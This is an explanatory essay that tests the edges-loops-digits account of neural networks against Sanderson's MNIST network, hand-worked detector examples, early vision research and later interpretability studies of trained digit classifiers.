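# The layered feature-detector picture of neural networks and what trained networks learn

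## The digit network and how one of its neurons works

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A training procedure adjusts the network's thousands or billions of internal numbers until its outputs are right on labelled examples. Nobody writes the rules for sorting images, so we can't tell from the training procedure alone what the neurons in the middle layers have learned to respond to. A popular answer, the layered picture, is that neurons in the first layer after the input detect edges, neurons in the next layer combine edges into parts such as loops and lines, and the last layer combines the parts into whole digits or objects.

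Many people met this answer in 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a course of animated lessons by Grant Sanderson that began on 5 October 2017. Sanderson presented it as a hope about one small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Eleven days later, in 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, he examined the trained network and found weights that seemed "almost random". Even so, the slides of the University of Oxford's *Neural Networks* (2025) still presented the picture to mathematics students in November 2025 as a reason for having layers. Sanderson's network is small enough to work through with pencil and paper, so it is a good place to start.

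### The images

The network learns from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits, each labeled with the correct digit. LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *THE MNIST DATABASE* how they built it from two collections issued by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST had meant the first, written by Census Bureau employees, for training and the second, written by high-school students and much messier, for testing. A poor test score might then reflect only the change of writers. So they drew half of each MNIST set from each collection and made sure that no writer's digits appeared in both sets.

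They also shrank every digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and placed it in a 28 by 28 field, with the digit's centre of mass in the middle. Every digit therefore reaches the network at about the same size and in about the same place. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the original processing, whose exact steps had been lost, and found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Training on correctly centred images instead gives substantially worse results on the standard test.

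MNIST is an easy test. Random guessing gets about 10 percent right. The chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* in Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes a program that measures only how dark an image is overall and picks the digit with the nearest average darkness. It gets 22 percent right. In the results that LeCun and colleagues list, a linear classifier, which scores each digit by one weighted sum of the pixels and has no middle layers, gets 88 percent right, and the best entry, a committee of 35 networks from 2012, misclassifies 0.23 percent of the images. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, researchers widely consider MNIST too easy for present-day work. A high score on it is weak evidence about what goes on inside a network, since a program with no intermediate features can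 classify most of the digits correctly.

### The layers and their 13,002 numbers

3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* first describes a neuron as something that holds a number between 0 and 1, called its activation. The network's input layer has 784 neurons, one for each of the 28 × 28 pixels, with 0 for empty background and 1 for full ink. (Sanderson draws the digits white on black and Nielsen draws them black on white, but ink is the high number in both, and "bright" below means ink.) Next come two layers of 16 neurons each, called hidden layers because they are neither input nor output. The output layer has 10 neurons, one per digit, and the most active one is the network's answer. Sanderson counts the input as the first layer, so the "second layer" in the videos is the first hidden layer.

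Sanderson says he chose two hidden layers because they suited his explanation, in which one layer detects edges and the next detects parts, and sixteen neurons because they fitted nicely on the screen.

The network is fully connected, so each neuron after the input layer receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Each connection has a number called its weight, and each neuron after the input layer also has a number called its bias. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

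| Between | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels and first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 | 12,560 |
| First and second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 | 272 |
| Second hidden layer and output | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Whole network | 12,960 | 42 | 13,002 |

Nearly 97 percent of the network's 13,002 parameters belong to the first hidden layer. Once the parameters are fixed, the network is an ordinary mathematical function that takes 784 numbers and returns 10.

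### The formula for one neuron

Every neuron after the input layer computes its activation in the same way:

a = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations in the layer before, w is the neuron's list of weights, and w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one term per incoming connection. For a neuron in the first hidden layer that makes 784 terms, one per pixel. The bias b is then added on, and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

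σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At z = 0 the sigmoid gives exactly 0.5. It gives 0.993 at z = 5 and 0.007 at z = −5, so outside a fairly narrow band the neuron is close to fully on or fully off. The bias moves that band. In Sanderson's example, the bias is −10, so the weighted sum has to pass 10 before the activation rises above 0.5.

The smooth curve makes training easier. The perceptron, an older artificial neuron that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s, outputs 1 when the weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. As Nielsen points out, a tiny change in one weight can flip a perceptron from 0 to 1 and disrupt everything downstream, which makes gradual improvement hard. With the sigmoid, a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. Smooth or not, the function needs some curve or bend, because a stack of layers that only multiply and add can do nothing that a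 single layer could not. Newer networks mostly use a simpler function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged.

### What a weight grid shows

A neuron in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel, so its 784 weights can be drawn as a 28 by 28 picture. 3Blue1Brown colours positive weights blue and negative weights red, with brighter colours for larger magnitudes. Ink raises the neuron's activation on blue pixels, lowers it on red pixels, and makes almost no difference where the weight is near zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the image that activates the neuron most has full ink on every blue pixel and none on any red one.

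The grid leaves out the bias, so it does not show how close a match the neuron needs before it becomes active. It also does not show what later layers do with the activation. The method works only for neurons connected directly to the pixels. A neuron in the second hidden layer has 16 weights, each attached to another neuron, and those weights mean little until one knows what the 16 neurons respond to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same situation in much larger image networks, where researchers often print the first layer's weights, which connect directly to the colours of the image, but have seldom looked at the rest.

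### A stroke detector worked by hand

Can a neuron of this kind pick out a short horizontal stroke? 3Blue1Brown argues with coloured pixels that it can. A small case with numbers makes the argument exact. Take a patch of 3 rows by 5 columns somewhere in the image, give the neuron these weights on it, and set the other 769 weights to zero:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
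| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose the bias is −3. If the middle row is bright and the outer rows are dark, the weighted sum is 5 × 1 = 5. Adding the bias gives 2, so the activation is σ(2), about 0.88. Other patterns in the patch give the following results.

| Bright pixels in the patch | Weighted sum | With bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle row only | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
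| All fifteen | 5 − 5 = 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Top row only | −2.5 | −5.5 | 0.004 |
| Middle column only | 1 − 1 = 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Middle and bottom rows | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| None | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |

The negative weights make this neuron a stroke detector. If the weights in the outer rows were zero, a fully bright patch would score 5 before the bias, the same as the stroke, and the neuron would output 0.88 for both. With the negative weights in place, the ink above and below cancels the ink in the middle, so a fully bright patch has no more effect than an empty one.

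The detector also works at only one position. Moving the same stroke up by one row lowers the activation from 0.88 to 0.004, less than with no ink, because the stroke now lies entirely on negative weights. A sideways shift that leaves four of the five middle pixels covered lowers the activation only to σ(1), or 0.73. A stroke well away from the patch falls on zero weights and has no effect. A patch of this size fits into a 28 by 28 image in 26 × 24 = 624 places. A fully connected network would need a separate neuron for each place, with its own copy of the weights, but the first hidden layer has only sixteen neurons.

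Sanderson uses "edge" to mean a thin bright stroke with dark on both sides. In vision research, an edge is a step in brightness, a boundary with light on one side and dark on the other, so a pen stroke has two, one along each side. Image-processing textbooks list weights in the pattern above (usually −1, 2, −1) under line detection. A neuron that detects a horizontal step could instead have weights of −1 along the top row, 0 along the middle and +1 along the bottom. With the same bias of −3, that neuron outputs 0.88 when the lower two rows are bright and only 0.05 for the thin stroke in the middle row. The stroke detector outputs 0.38 for the step. The difference matters when comparing the digit network with networks for photographs, where "edge" normally has its technical meaning.

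### How training sets the weights

In practice, a program sets the weights. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* describes the usual method. All 13,002 parameters start at random values, so the network's first answers are useless. For each training image, the program compares the ten outputs with their targets, which are 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine, and adds up the squares of the differences. If the image shows a 3 and the network outputs 0.4 for 3, 0.5 for 8 and 0 for everything else, the total is 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. The average of these totals over all the training images is the cost. Calculus then gives the slope of the cost with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the cost would rise or fall if that parameter alone grew a little. The list of 13,002 slopes is the gradient. The program moves each parameter a small step against its slope,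 computes the gradient again at the new position, and repeats. People usually picture this as a ball rolling downhill, though the landscape has 13,002 dimensions and many valleys. The process ends in a valley that depends on the random start and may not be the deepest.

The cost uses squared differences because most small changes to the weights don't change the number of correct answers, so that count gives no slope to follow. Nielsen trained a network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons, estimating each gradient from a random batch of ten images to save time. It classified 9,129 of the 10,000 test images correctly after one pass through the training data and 9,542 at its best, within 30 passes. With steps about thirty times larger, the same network did no better than guessing. Nothing in this procedure refers to strokes or loops, since the hidden neurons affect the cost only through the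 ten outputs.

### How a convolutional network differs

A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If someone rearranged the 784 pixels by the same fixed rule in every image, the digits would become unreadable to a person, but training would go just as well. A convolutional network, the type that came to dominate image recognition, builds the layout of the image into its connections. In the example that Nielsen works through in a later chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, each neuron of the first hidden layer takes input from only a 5 by 5 window of pixels. The layer has one neuron for each of the window's 24 × 24 possible positions, and all 576 neurons use the same 25 weights and the same bias. They therefore detect the same pattern at every position with only 26 parameters. The stroke detector above would need 16 parameters to cover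 all 624 of its positions. A real network learns many such patterns side by side. Twenty of them take 520 parameters, compared with 23,550 for a fully connected layer of 30 neurons, although Nielsen warns that the two designs differ too much for a direct comparison of the counts. A pooling step often follows, which keeps only the strongest activation in each block of 2 by 2 neurons and so discards the pattern's exact position.

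Sharing weights in this way helps even on MNIST, where centring the digits has already removed much of the variation in position. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons misclassified 3.05 percent of the test images, while the convolutional network LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95 percent.

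## What the edges, loops and digits picture claims

In the account 3Blue1Brown published in October 2017, Sanderson works backwards from the output to explain why a digit network should have middle layers instead of connecting the pixels straight to the ten outputs. He suggests that people recognize digits by piecing together loops and lines, and he hopes that each neuron in the second hidden layer corresponds to one such part. For example, one neuron would have an activation close to 1 whenever the image has any roughly loop-shaped pattern near the top. The output layer would then only have to learn which combinations of parts make which digits.

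Sanderson admits that this "just kicks the problem down the road", because something still has to recognize the loop. He breaks the loop into several short edges, and a long line, as in a 1, a 4 or a 7, into one long edge or a row of short ones. Each neuron in the first hidden layer might therefore correspond to one short edge in one place. An image of a 9 would activate the neurons for all its edges, which would activate the neurons for an upper loop and a long line, which would activate the output neuron for 9.

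He presents this only as a hope about the network, writing "we might hope", "the hope would be" and "our hope might be". He calls it "another question" whether the trained network works this way, and his follow-up lesson found that it does not. He also gives a general reason to expect layers to help, which is that many tasks break down into levels of abstraction. In speech, for example, raw audio makes up distinct sounds, which make up syllables, words and phrases. But speech would have these levels even if no network used them.

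Sanderson's lesson recommends Nielsen's textbook, Neural Networks and Deep Learning, which has an earlier and simpler version of the idea. Nielsen wants to explain why a digit network has ten output neurons when four on-off outputs, with 2⁴ = 16 combinations, could encode the answer. He supposes, "for the sake of argument", that four neurons in his network's single hidden layer each detect one quarter of a 0, by weighting the pixels that the quarter covers heavily and the rest lightly. If all four are active, that is good evidence that the digit is a 0. With only four outputs, one would have to indicate the leading binary digit of the answer, which is 1 for 8 and 9 and 0 for the other digits, a distinction that doesn't correspond to any simple shape.

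Nielsen then calls the whole story "just a heuristic". He writes that the network doesn't have to work this way, and that a clever learning algorithm might find weights that make four outputs enough. His evidence for ten outputs is that the network with ten learns to recognize digits better than the one with four. His version has no edges, only pixels, pieces and digits, and the pieces have fixed positions. He doesn't mention negative weights, and without them a solid blot of ink would activate all four neurons at least as strongly as a 0.

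### Four claims that can fail separately

The layered picture combines several claims. Evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for all of them, so it helps to number them separately.

| Claim | Exact statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each neuron stands for one nameable thing | For each hidden neuron, a person can name one property of the input such that the neuron is active when the property is present and inactive otherwise | A neuron that is active for several unrelated things, or for no pattern that anyone can describe |
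| 2. Features grow more complex with depth | Features in later layers are arrangements of the simpler kinds of feature in earlier layers | Patterns for whole digits in the first hidden layer, or later features no more complex than the early ones |
| 3. The weights build later features from earlier ones | The network computes a later feature by combining the features that are its parts, as edges are parts of a loop | A loop feature that stays the same when someone switches off the edge features |
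| 4. Training finds this arrangement unaided | Gradient descent from random weights, with only images and digit labels, produces what claims 1 to 3 describe | A trained network that classifies well without the arrangement, or one that has it only because a designer built it in |

Claim 1 requires a neuron to be active for the feature it is named after and largely inactive otherwise. A neuron that is active for every upper loop may also be active for many other things, and a researcher who looks only at the few images that activate it most can miss this. The name must also fit images that did not suggest it. Some activation for other patterns is acceptable, since even the hand-made stroke detector of the previous section had an activation of 0.38 when ink also filled the row below the stroke. A neuron with no obvious name is weaker evidence against the claim than a neuron with two unrelated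 triggers, because the researcher may just have failed to think of the right name.

In claim 2, one feature is more complex than another if describing it requires describing an arrangement of features like the other. A loop is more complex than an edge because it is an arrangement of edges, while a blob of ink that covers half the image is larger than an edge but no more complex. The difference between size and complexity matters for convolutional networks because the image area that a neuron depends on grows with depth regardless of training. With 5 by 5 windows and a 2 by 2 pooling step, a neuron in the first convolutional layer depends on 5 × 5 pixels and one in the second on 14 × 14. Testing claim 2 therefore requires checking what the neuron responds to within that area. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first hidden layer is connected to all 784 pixels, so the design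 does not force small features to come first.

Claim 3 is trivially true if it means only that the second hidden layer of the digit network computes from the first, because the first layer's sixteen activations are its only input. The claim worth testing is that the network detects loops by combining edges. A network could contain edge neurons and a loop neuron and still detect the loop from something else, such as ink around an empty centre. One test is to read the weights between the two layers, and another is to set an edge neuron's activation to zero and see whether the loop neuron's activation falls. Claim 3 could also be true where claim 1 is false, if the network represents edges and loops as patterns over groups of neurons.

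Only claim 4 is about training, so a network with hand-set weights can satisfy the other three without providing any evidence for claim 4. "Unaided" rules out labels for the parts, weights that start out as edge detectors, and connections that force a hierarchy. The result of training depends on the random starting weights, so a single trained network is only one sample.

### Where the picture came from

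The idea of recognition by parts is older than networks that learn by gradient descent. Oliver Selfridge of MIT proposed a model of it at a symposium in November 1958, according to History of Information's *Selfridge's Model for Learning and Adaptation to a Complex Environment*. The rival theory was template matching, in which a program or a brain compares the whole image with a stored pattern for each letter. An unfamiliar typeface or a slight tilt spoils the match, and nobody could store a template for every variant.

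Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) proposed many small units, which he called demons, working in parallel. An image demon records the picture. Each feature demon looks for one thing, such as a short straight line. Above the feature demons, each letter has its own cognitive demon, which shouts louder the more of that letter's features are present. A decision demon picks the loudest. When the picture is an R, the R demon shouts loudest, but the P demon also shouts because P shares most of R's features. In the online demonstration for *Sensation & Perception, 4e* (Oxford University Press), students can click on a cognitive demon to see which feature demons it listens to.

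The demonstration gives such neat answers because the model satisfies claims 1 and 3 by design. It satisfies claim 2 in a limited form, with one step from features to letters. It gives little support to claim 4. Selfridge did want a process that improves itself on problems nobody can fully specify in advance, but in the usual version of the model, a person supplies the features, and learning only adjusts how much weight each letter demon gives each feature demon. He also preferred nearly independent modules because they are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact. That is a good reason for an engineer who changes one part at a time, but it doesn't apply to gradient descent, which adjusts every weight at once.

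Evidence from brains came at about the same time, when the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) wrote that the light patterns that best activate cells at one stage of the visual pathway may not be the best at the next. They hoped to learn from such differences what each stage contributes. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) describes a larger study, in which they examined 303 cells in 40 anaesthetized cats by shining spots, slits and edges of light on a screen in front of them.

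They classed 233 of the cells as simple. Many of these had the same layout as the stroke detector in the previous section, with a narrow strip where light raised the cell's firing and a strip on either side where light lowered it. Light over the whole area had little or no effect, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Other simple cells had two regions side by side and responded best to a boundary between light and dark, which is an edge in the technical sense. They studied 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli. They could not map those cells' regions with the same certainty, and thought some might prove to be complex.

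Hubel and Wiesel called the other 70 cells complex. These cells also needed a slit, bar or edge at the right angle, but it could lie anywhere within a larger area. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives input from simple cells that prefer the same angle but have staggered positions. Each simple cell would receive input from a row of cells in the lateral geniculate body, the relay station between the eye and the cortex.

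These recordings are good evidence for something like claim 1 at an early stage of a cat's vision, though the choice of stimuli limits it. Hubel and Wiesel had to find what activated a complex cell by trial and error, and they warned that they might over- or underestimate the complexity of the best stimulus. The support for claim 2 is mixed. A complex cell responds to the same sort of edge as a simple cell, but the edge's exact position matters less. Hubel and Wiesel remarked that their supposed higher-order cells were in a sense less selective than the cells feeding them, and none of the types they described responded to a loop or any other composite shape. For claim 3, they offered only a proposed wiring, which they called "obviously tentative" because they had no direct evidence of how the cortex transforms its input. The experiments did not test claim 4, which is about artificial networks.

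Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the proposal into a program. He published a preliminary report in 1979 and the full account in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980). There he conceded that the hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since some complex cells receive input directly from the relay station. He kept it as a model of the main flow of information and extended it upwards to a last stage whose cells each respond to one whole pattern.

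The neocognitron alternates two kinds of layer. S-cells, named after simple cells, detect features. C-cells are named after complex cells. A C-cell is active whenever at least one of a group of S-cells detecting the same feature at neighbouring positions is strongly active, so a small shift of the pattern makes no difference. The S-cells form planes, and all the cells in a plane apply the same weights at different positions, as in a convolutional network. Learning requires no labels. Each time a pattern appears, the program finds the most active S-cell in each small area and keeps at most one per plane. It strengthens each selected cell's connections from the active inputs and makes the same change throughout that cell's plane. Different planes therefore learn to detect different features. In Fukushima's simulation, each pattern came to activate only one C-cell in the last layer, wherever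 the pattern appeared.

The neocognitron learned some of its features, unlike the usual version of Pandemonium, so it gives claim 4 some support. Its last layer also satisfies claim 1, at least for the training patterns. But Fukushima designed much of the hierarchy beforehand. He fixed the connections from S-cells to C-cells, made the cells' windows wider with depth, and gave the planes weak, non-random initial preferences for different orientations. The network's agreement with claims 2 and 3 comes in good part from this layout. Unlike the digit network's training, his learning rule uses no labels and has no loss function to minimize.

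Yuille and Kersten (2026) write in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* that findings about the visual cortex inspired Fukushima's model, while LeCun and colleagues built their 1989 convolutional networks by modifying multi-layer perceptrons, which are fully connected networks whose weights can be learned through training. On this account, the idea of a hierarchy and the method of learning weights came from different sources, and evidence for a hierarchy in cats does not establish what training will produce in a network.

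### The argument from parts to layers

Without the biology, the picture rests on an argument about shapes, which starts from the observation that digits have parts. A 9, for example, has roughly a loop at the top and a stroke at the lower right. But handwriting varies. People write a 4 open or closed and a 7 with or without a bar. Nielsen uses the rule for 9 to show how an intuition about shapes leads to "a morass of exceptions and caveats" when someone tries to make it precise. He also points out that seeing is almost entirely unconscious, so the feeling that we assemble a digit from its parts is weak evidence that we do. A classifier can also ignore the parts, as the linear classifier in the previous section does.

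The next step in the argument is that the parts consist of edges. This is hard to dispute, since any pen line can be divided into short strokes. But an image can be divided in many other ways, such as into rows of pixels, blobs of ink or Nielsen's quarters, and geometry gives no reason to choose one division over another as the basis for recognition.

A better reason to favour edges and loops is that a layered network can reuse them. Suppose people draw the loop of a 9 in ten ways and the tail in ten ways. A program that matches whole digits needs 10 × 10 = 100 templates for the 9 alone, while one that detects parts needs 10 + 10 = 20 detectors, and some of the loop detectors will also work for the 8. The difference grows with the number of parts. But training favours reusing neurons only if doing so also reduces the errors at the outputs.

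The argument also holds only if a neuron can compute each step. The stroke detector computes the step from pixels to edges. A neuron in the next layer can detect a loop by combining four stroke detectors, placed along the top, bottom, left and right of a small ring, with a weight of 5 on each and a bias of −15. Each stroke detector has an activation of 0.88 when its stroke is present and 0.05 when it is not.

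| Strokes present | Weighted sum | With bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 × 3.52 = 17.6 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| Three | 5 × 2.69 = 13.45 | −1.55 | 0.18 |
| Two | 5 × 1.86 = 9.3 | −5.7 | 0.003 |

The neuron is active only for the complete ring, and an output neuron could detect a 9 in the same way by combining a ring and a stroke. Sanderson asks his audience to imagine setting every weight like this by hand, which he finds "fun and horrifying". But this neuron detects only a ring of one size in one place. He hoped for a neuron that responds to any loop near the top, which would take many more edge detectors than the sixteen neurons of the first hidden layer could supply.

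With enough neurons, someone could build a network by hand that satisfies claims 1, 2 and 3. Claim 4 does not follow, because training stops at any weights that give a low value of the cost function, and the argument is no reason to expect those to be the hand-built ones. Nielsen explains in the same chapter that a perceptron with two inputs, a weight of −2 on each and a bias of 3 outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. This is a NAND gate, and networks of NAND gates can carry out any computation. A large enough network could therefore recognize digits by edges and loops, or by any other method that a computer can run, so its ability to use one of these methods is no evidence that training will lead to it.

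## What the trained digit network contains

In his follow-up 3Blue1Brown lesson, Sanderson tested claim 4, that training produces edges and loops unaided. He reports that the trained network classifies about 96 percent of new images correctly, and that changing the hidden layers and other tweaks raise this to about 98 percent. On 10,000 test images, that is roughly 400 mistakes, or 200 after the tweaks, and Sanderson finds some of the misread digits tricky too. The hidden layers must do something useful, because the linear classifier in LeCun and colleagues' results gets only 88 percent. But many different sets of weights could give 96 percent, so Sanderson examined the weights to see whether the network had learned edges and loops.

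### The weight grids

Sanderson writes that the first hidden layer of this network did not learn to detect small edges at all. Its weights looked "almost random" to him, with a few loose patterns and some "strange blobby shapes".

The grids are strong evidence against claim 4, because one network that classifies well without edge detectors shows that training doesn't have to produce them. The grids are weaker evidence against claim 1, that each neuron stands for one thing a person can name. Sanderson judged them by eye, and a blob he found strange might still have a name, such as ink in the lower left. He also looked only at the first hidden layer. Neurons in the second, where he had hoped for loops and lines, have no weight grids, and he did not test them another way. If one of them did respond to loops, it would have to compute them from blobs, which would contradict claim 3, that the network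 builds loops out of edges, but not claim 1.

Part of the random look comes from weights that training barely changed. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so a weight on a pixel that is blank in every training image keeps its random starting value. In MNIST, the pixels in the corners and along the border are blank in nearly all the images, so the speckle there is mostly left over from before training. It has almost no effect when the input is a real digit, and it isn't evidence of what the neuron learned.

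### The noise test

Sanderson also gave the network an image of random pixels, and it classified the image as a 5 about as confidently as it would a real 5. He would have expected an intelligent system to be uncertain, with all ten outputs low or about equal. He concludes that the network may recognize digits but "has no idea how to draw them", and he attributes much of this to the training. Every training image was a clear, centred digit, and nothing in the cost function pushed the network towards less confident answers.

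This explanation doesn't depend on whether the network detects edges, since a network full of edge detectors would learn from the same images and the same cost function. If each pixel of the noise is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, the positive and negative weights of the hand-made stroke detector from the first section cancel on average, and its weighted sum is within 0.8 of zero about two times in three. With the bias of −3, its activation is then between 0.02 and 0.10. A layer of such detectors would therefore respond to noise almost as it responds to a blank page. The ten outputs would depend on the later weights and biases, and because no training image showed a blank page, all ten might be low, as Sanderson wanted, or one might be close to 1.

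Noise affects blob-shaped weights more strongly. The average MNIST pixel has a value of about 0.13, so noise that averages 0.5 has nearly four times the total brightness of a typical digit. Much of it falls on border pixels whose weights are still random. The weighted sums can end up far outside their training range, at values that put the sigmoid close to 0 or 1.

Other digit networks show the same misplaced confidence. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes a test of an ordinary MNIST network on random images. The softmax function turns the network's outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the network's confidence. It was above 0.5 for most of the random images and above 0.9 for some. A modified network, whose neurons respond only within a limited region of the possible inputs, had the same accuracy of 97 percent on new digits, but its confidence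 on almost every random image was 0.1, equivalent to a blind guess among ten digits.

Convolutional networks are better suited to detecting edges, but they can be just as confident about nonsense. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) evolved images by making random changes and keeping those that raised the scores from one such network, LeNet. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced images that look like static but that LeNet labelled as digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence. This test is harsher than Sanderson's because it searches for images that fool the network. Still, a network's confidence about nonsense images is a poor guide to whether it detects edges.

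### Templates, half loops and rough grids

Weight grids are easiest to read in a network with no hidden layers. ml4a's *Looking inside neural nets*, a chapter of a course on machine learning for artists, shows one in which the 784 pixels connect directly to the ten outputs. Each output's grid looks like a blurry version of its digit, similar to an average of many examples. The grid for 0 has high weights where zeros usually have ink and low weights in the middle, where a 0 has its hole and other digits often have ink. A weight pattern that resembles a whole digit instead of a part is called a template. It forms because each weight affects only one digit's score, so training can set it to whatever value suits that digit.

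Templates work only when the images in each class are centred and look alike. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the grids in ml4a's network without hidden layers show little beyond average colours, such as blue around the edges for airplanes and ships. The network's accuracy is 37 percent.

When ml4a inserts a hidden layer of ten neurons into the digit network, each weight in the first layer affects all ten outputs, and the clean templates disappear. ml4a describes some of the new grids as pseudo-digits and others as half loops, diagonal lines and holes. The output for 1 gives more weight to hidden neurons whose grids are strong in the middle, where the stroke of a 1 usually is. This is closer to the layered picture than what Sanderson found, but the half loops are computed directly from the pixels, with no edge neurons before them, and they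 share a layer with patterns for almost whole digits. That counts against claim 2, that features grow more complex with depth.

The readability of a grid also depends on training details that hardly affect accuracy. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example from the manual of a widely used programming library, trains a network with one hidden layer of 40 neurons and displays sixteen of the grids. To save time, it makes only eight passes through the training data, and it gets 95.3 percent of the test images right, close to Sanderson's figure. According to the accompanying text, longer training would give the weights "a much smoother spatial appearance". Short training may also explain some of the roughness in Sanderson's grids, although smoother weights would not by themselves make the neurons edge detectors.

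Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, compared two networks without hidden layers that both classify about 92.5 percent of MNIST correctly. The first scores each digit with a weighted sum, as is usual, and training can keep lowering the cost, also called the loss, by raising the correct digit's score without limit. The second uses the distance between the image and the digit's list of weights, so the loss is lowest when the weights equal the image. Only the second network's weights end up looking like clean digits. A grid of weights can therefore be hard to read even when the network only scores an image against ten patterns.

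Blobs can also appear when a network is trained without digit labels. Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, trained a deep belief network, which needs no labels and learns to generate images like the training images. Some of the 500 neurons in its first hidden layer responded to a small area of the image, but others had only a diffuse blob.

### Neurons that count against a digit

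The layered picture describes neurons by what they detect, but a neuron can be just as useful for ruling digits out. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, analysed a network much like Sanderson's, with 64 neurons in the first hidden layer, 16 in the second and ReLU in place of the sigmoid. They read the weights that connect the 16 neurons to the ten outputs and found that no digit relies on a single neuron. For five digits, they name the neurons with the most notable weights:

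| Digit | Neurons that count for it | Neurons that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2, 3 |

This mixture is compatible with the layered picture, in which the output for 9 would also combine several neurons and could have negative weights for parts that a 9 lacks. The individual neurons are harder to fit into that picture. Neuron 6 raises the outputs for both 0 and 1, whose strokes barely overlap, and it is hard to think of a loop or line that both digits have.

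Yerrapati and colleagues also make a picture of each neuron by averaging the images that activate it and subtracting the average of the images that don't. Averaging merges unrelated triggers into one picture, so it can't show whether a neuron represents one thing.

A neuron can help rule out a digit without detecting a stroke, corner or loop. Most of a 7's ink is near the top, so centring the image by mass moves the 7 down, and its foot reaches lower in the frame than the foot of a 1. A neuron that responds to any ink near the bottom can therefore provide evidence against a 1.

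Oursland (2024) proposes in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* that a small activation can be the informative one. On this view, a hidden neuron measures how far an image is from a learned pattern, and a neuron that looks like a 0 detector may be measuring the distance from every other digit. Oursland trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and then altered their hidden activations. Scaling the activations to between 10 and 200 percent of their normal size, or capping them at half their maximum, did not significantly change accuracy. But in the ReLU network, shifting them down by more than 3 percent of their range or up by more than 2 percent reduced accuracy.

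The scaling result is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying every hidden activation by the same positive number multiplies every output's weighted sum by that number, so the largest output stays the largest if we ignore the output biases. A shift changes the ten sums by different amounts, so it can change which output is largest. The capping result is more informative because it shows that the exact size of a strong activation matters little.

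Oursland (2025) ran a second set of experiments in *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, using networks with 128 hidden neurons whose output layers had to use either large or small values to mark a match. With ReLU, accuracy was 56 percent when large values marked the match and 96 percent when small ones did, as the theory predicts. With absolute values, the order reversed, with 96 percent for large and 92 percent for small. Oursland accepts that this complicates the hypothesis. A neuron could still be active for everything except one digit, and it would then fail claim 1 as worded but be just as easy to name.

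Weights and averages show only what a neuron might contribute. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) tested what groups of hidden neurons do in a LeNet network with over 99 percent accuracy. The experiments identified the neurons that count in favour of a chosen digit and changed their activations to try to make the network answer with that digit. This worked about 60 percent of the time for every digit except 3, 4 and 9. These groups of neurons therefore affect which digit the network chooses, but changing them often wasn't enough to determine the answer.

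### The same accuracy with 20 neurons and with 2,048

Individual neurons are easier to interpret in a narrow layer than in a wide one. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in the width of their last hidden layer, which was fully connected. One network had 20 neurons in that layer and another had 2,048, and both classified 99.0 percent of the test images correctly.

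To see what the layer responds to as a whole, the researchers ran many digits through each network and grouped the images that produced similar activations across all the layer's neurons. For each group, a program searched for an image that would reproduce the group's average activations. They ran the same search for randomly chosen single neurons. In the narrow network, both searches produced images that resemble digits. In the wide network, the single-neuron images were unreadable, but the group images were clear and showed finer distinctions than those from the narrow network. The wide network had separate groups for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar.

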